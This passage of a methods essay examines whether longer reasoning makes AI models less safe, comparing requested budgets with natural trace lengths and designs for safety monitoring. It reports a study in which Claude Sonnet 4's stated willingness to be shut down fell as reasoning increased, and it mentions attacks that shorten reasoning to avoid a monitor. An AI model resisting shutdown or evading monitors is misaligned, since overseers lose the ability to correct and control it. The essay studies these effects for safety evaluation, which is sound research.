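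The samples needed for a better safety comparison already exist. Hägele and colleagues drew 30 responses to each safety question and recorded the token count for each. On one question about disconnection, which they chose for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every sample. Splitting the responses to each such question at their median token count would show whether longer traces led to the less safe option more often. This comparison would still cover only what models say about themselves, not whether they help with harmful requests.

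### The same puzzles under two set-ups

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran the same tasks with requested and natural reasoning lengths. They were looking for inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as the model reasons more.

In their "controlled overthinking" set-up, the researchers used a system prompt to give the model a token budget, add a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and instruct it in capital letters to use all its thinking tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They ran every question three times at each budget and averaged all the answers at that budget, however long the traces were.

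In the "natural overthinking" set-up, the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a budget. They drew five responses per question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated accuracy at each rank across all questions. Every question contributes one response to each rank, so differences in difficulty between questions can't produce a trend in accuracy.

The results for natural and requested length differed most clearly on 200 logic puzzles, in which the model uses a list of clues to work out who or what belongs in each position. Accuracy fell as natural length increased for all nine models. When the researchers requested more reasoning, accuracy rose overall for four models, though not steadily for all four, and showed no clear trend for the other five.

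In another task, models answered a trivial counting question surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. In one prompt, they had to say how many fruits there are, given an apple and an orange and a riddle about a 61% probability that the two are particular varieties. Natural and requested length also gave conflicting results for some models on this task.

| Task and model | Accuracy as requested reasoning rises | Accuracy as natural length rises |
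| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Rises | Falls |
| Logic puzzles, o3-mini | Rises | Falls |
| Counting, Qwen3-32B | Rises, then levels off | Falls |
| Counting, DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Falls |
| Counting, Claude Opus 4 | Falls | Falls |

With five pieces of irrelevant mathematics in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest traces to 30% on its longest. A developer who saw only that result might cap the model's reasoning, although requesting shorter reasoning made no clear difference to accuracy. The case for a smaller budget is much stronger for Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as reasoning grew longer, with both natural and requested lengths, so the drop at higher budgets can't be explained only by which runs happened to be long.

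Gema and colleagues read the longest natural traces for the logic puzzles and found models testing too many hypotheses and second-guessing their own deductions. They suggest that an explicit budget may discourage this. It is also possible that the models wrote more because they had lost track of the clues.

### Confusion as a cause of both length and error

One objection to these findings is that confusion on a particular run may cause both the longer reasoning and the error. The abandoned attempts in mathematics traces are an example of such confusion.

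This objection is strong against the natural set-up. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in four runs out of five, but in the fifth it gets confused, writes its longest trace and fails. If this happens on every puzzle, accuracy is 100% at the four shorter ranks and 0% at the longest. Ranking within each question removes the effect of difficulty, as Gema and colleagues intended, but not the effect of confusion, which varies between runs of the same question.

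The objection is much weaker against the controlled set-up. A confused run at a budget of 1,024 tokens stays in the average for that budget, however long it becomes. If one run in five fails at every budget, the accuracy curve is flat at 80%. A higher budget might make confusion more common, but that would be a real effect of the budget, and a developer would want to include it.

The controlled results are open to a different objection, because the instruction may do more than lengthen the trace. Gema and colleagues also tested a version of the instruction that told models they didn't need to use the whole budget. On the logic puzzles, larger budgets made o3-mini more accurate under the original instruction and less accurate under this one. The wording of the instruction can therefore affect the direction of the result.

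Gema and colleagues report self-preservation results only for the controlled set-up. The test has 953 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model is okay with being unplugged now that a better assistant exists. As reasoning increased, Claude Sonnet 4's willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and DeepSeek-R1's stayed between 71% and 72%.

Confusion on individual runs can't easily explain the fall for Claude Sonnet 4, because each figure averages all the runs at a given budget. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, even though the researchers focused on this test, out of 15, because its trends were clear. Even if the three repetitions of each question added no information, the standard error of the difference would be only about 2.3 points.

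A more serious concern is that the instructions also differed. With reasoning off, the system prompt told the model to answer directly without thinking, while the other prompts told it to analyse the problem and use its full budget. Some of the 13-point fall could come from that difference in wording. The answers are also statements about being shut down, not attempts to avoid it, and the model often questioned whether its stated preference was real. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

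The self-preservation test has no natural-length version, so we can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4's longer traces at a fixed budget also expressed less willingness to be turned off. The opposing trends that Gema and colleagues found on the same task all concern accuracy.

### A model in which both results are true

In this invented example, a researcher runs one harmful prompt many times at two budgets. At each budget, 20% of traces get stuck, which makes them 1,000 tokens longer.

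| Budget and type of trace | Share of traces at that budget | Tokens | Unsafe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, not stuck | 80% | 500 | 20% |
| Low, stuck | 20% | 1,500 | 40% |
| High, not stuck | 80% | 1,500 | 10% |
| High, stuck | 20% | 2,500 | 30% |

At the lower budget, 20% of answers after shorter traces and 40% of answers after longer traces are unsafe. At the higher budget, those rates are 10% and 30%. Shorter traces make up 80% of the total at both budgets, so raising the budget cuts the overall unsafe rate from 24% to 14%. Within each budget, however, the unsafe rate is 20 points higher after longer traces, and prompt fixed effects would not change that gap.

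The two comparisons give opposite slopes. The higher budget adds 1,000 tokens to the average trace and lowers the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points, while getting stuck also adds 1,000 tokens but raises the unsafe rate by 20 points. A developer who mistook the second figure for the effect of length would choose the low budget and get 10 more unsafe answers per 100 requests.

A trace of 1,500 tokens has a 10% risk of an unsafe answer if the developer set a high reasoning budget and a 40% risk if the model got stuck at the low budget. A researcher can't tell these cases apart from the token count alone. If the researcher combines equal numbers of runs from the two budgets and sorts them by length, the unsafe rate is 20% at 500 tokens, 16% at 1,500 and 30% at 2,500. A straight line fitted to the combined data rises by only 1.7 percentage points per 1,000 tokens, which might suggest that length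 hardly matters.

The budget could also change how often traces get stuck. If a share s of traces gets stuck at the high budget, the unsafe rate there is 10% + 20s percentage points, which reaches the low budget's 24% when s is 0.7. The high budget is therefore safer as long as fewer than 70% of its traces get stuck. Comparing the average unsafe rates at the two budgets already accounts for this effect.

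The figures don't show why stuck traces are less safe. Being stuck might itself raise the unsafe rate by 30 points, while the extra 1,000 tokens lower it by 10, as they do when they come from a larger budget. Or the extra text might account for the whole increase, raising the rate by 20 points as the model repeats the same reasoning. The researcher could test this by stopping stuck traces after 500 tokens and asking for an answer. The unsafe rate would be 50% under the first explanation and 20% under the second. Stopping a trace could also affect the answer, so the researcher should stop some ordinary traces at the same point for comparison.

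This test requires a way to recognise a stuck trace without using its length or outcome. Frequent self-correction may not be a reliable sign. On two kinds of puzzle, Wang found no significant difference in the density of self-corrections between right and wrong traces, after controlling for the puzzle and trace length. Prefix resampling is an alternative, since it can show where a trace becomes less likely to end safely.

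A purer test of length would add tokens with no useful content. *U-Space* (2026) did this to study measures of a model's uncertainty. In ordinary runs, the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. It then kept a question and its answer fixed and filled the reasoning block with increasingly long counting sequences ("1, 2, 3" and so on). Any change in the uncertainty score therefore had to come from the added tokens, not from a harder question or a different answer.

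A safety version would let the model write its own answer after the counting. If the unsafe rate stayed the same, the number of tokens alone would probably have little effect. But the result wouldn't apply to ordinary reasoning, which affects the answer through its content.

### Choosing a design for the decision

A monitoring team that can review only some of a model's answers needs a signal that predicts which ones are unsafe, but it may not need to know what makes long traces dangerous. In the invented example, reviewing every trace over 1,000 tokens at the low budget would cover 20% of the answers and find a third of the unsafe ones. At the high budget, the same threshold would flag every trace, but a threshold of 2,000 tokens would flag 20% of the answers and find 43% of the unsafe ones.

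Evidence from mathematics also suggests that teams should set thresholds separately for each use. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested length as a warning sign of wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark and found an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 across eight models. But of the signals tested, length transferred worst when it was fitted on one benchmark and applied to another.

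How well length predicts accuracy also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and 44.4% in the longest. For QwQ and Qwen3, which usually write long traces, accuracy was nearly the same in every group. These comparisons mix easy and hard problems. That would be a serious flaw in a study of whether length affects accuracy, but it doesn't matter for a monitor that uses length to predict errors on a similar mix.

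Very short traces may also deserve attention. Zaremba and colleagues point out that when an attack makes the model think less, a monitor can flag the unusually low compute.

The table sets out which decisions each design can inform. "Long" and "short" refer to natural lengths unless the row mentions a budget.

| Design | Estimand | Key assumption | Decision it can inform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
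| Pooled comparison | Difference in unsafe rate between long and short traces across a mix of prompts | Future prompts, model and budget resemble those in the data | Flagging long traces for review |
| Matching | The same difference among prompts alike in measured features | For a causal reading, no unmeasured prompt differences and no reverse causation | Flagging within a category; deciding whether a budget experiment is worth running |
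| Within-prompt comparison | Difference between longer and shorter traces of one prompt, averaged over prompts | For a causal reading, nothing that varies between runs affects both length and safety | Choosing among several answers to one prompt; finding mechanisms to test |
| Resampling from a fixed opening | Difference between longer and shorter continuations of one opening | No new decision or wrong turn after the cut affects both length and safety | Explaining a mechanism |
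| Dose-response curve | Effect of requesting one budget instead of another | The deployed model uses the same settings on similar prompts | Setting a budget |
| Instrumental-variable ratio | Effect per 1,000 tokens, weighted towards prompts whose traces lengthen most | The budget affects safety only through length and never shortens a trace | Explaining a mechanism |
| Added filler | Effect of extra tokens without useful content | The filler doesn't distract the model or act as a hint | Testing whether token count matters by itself |
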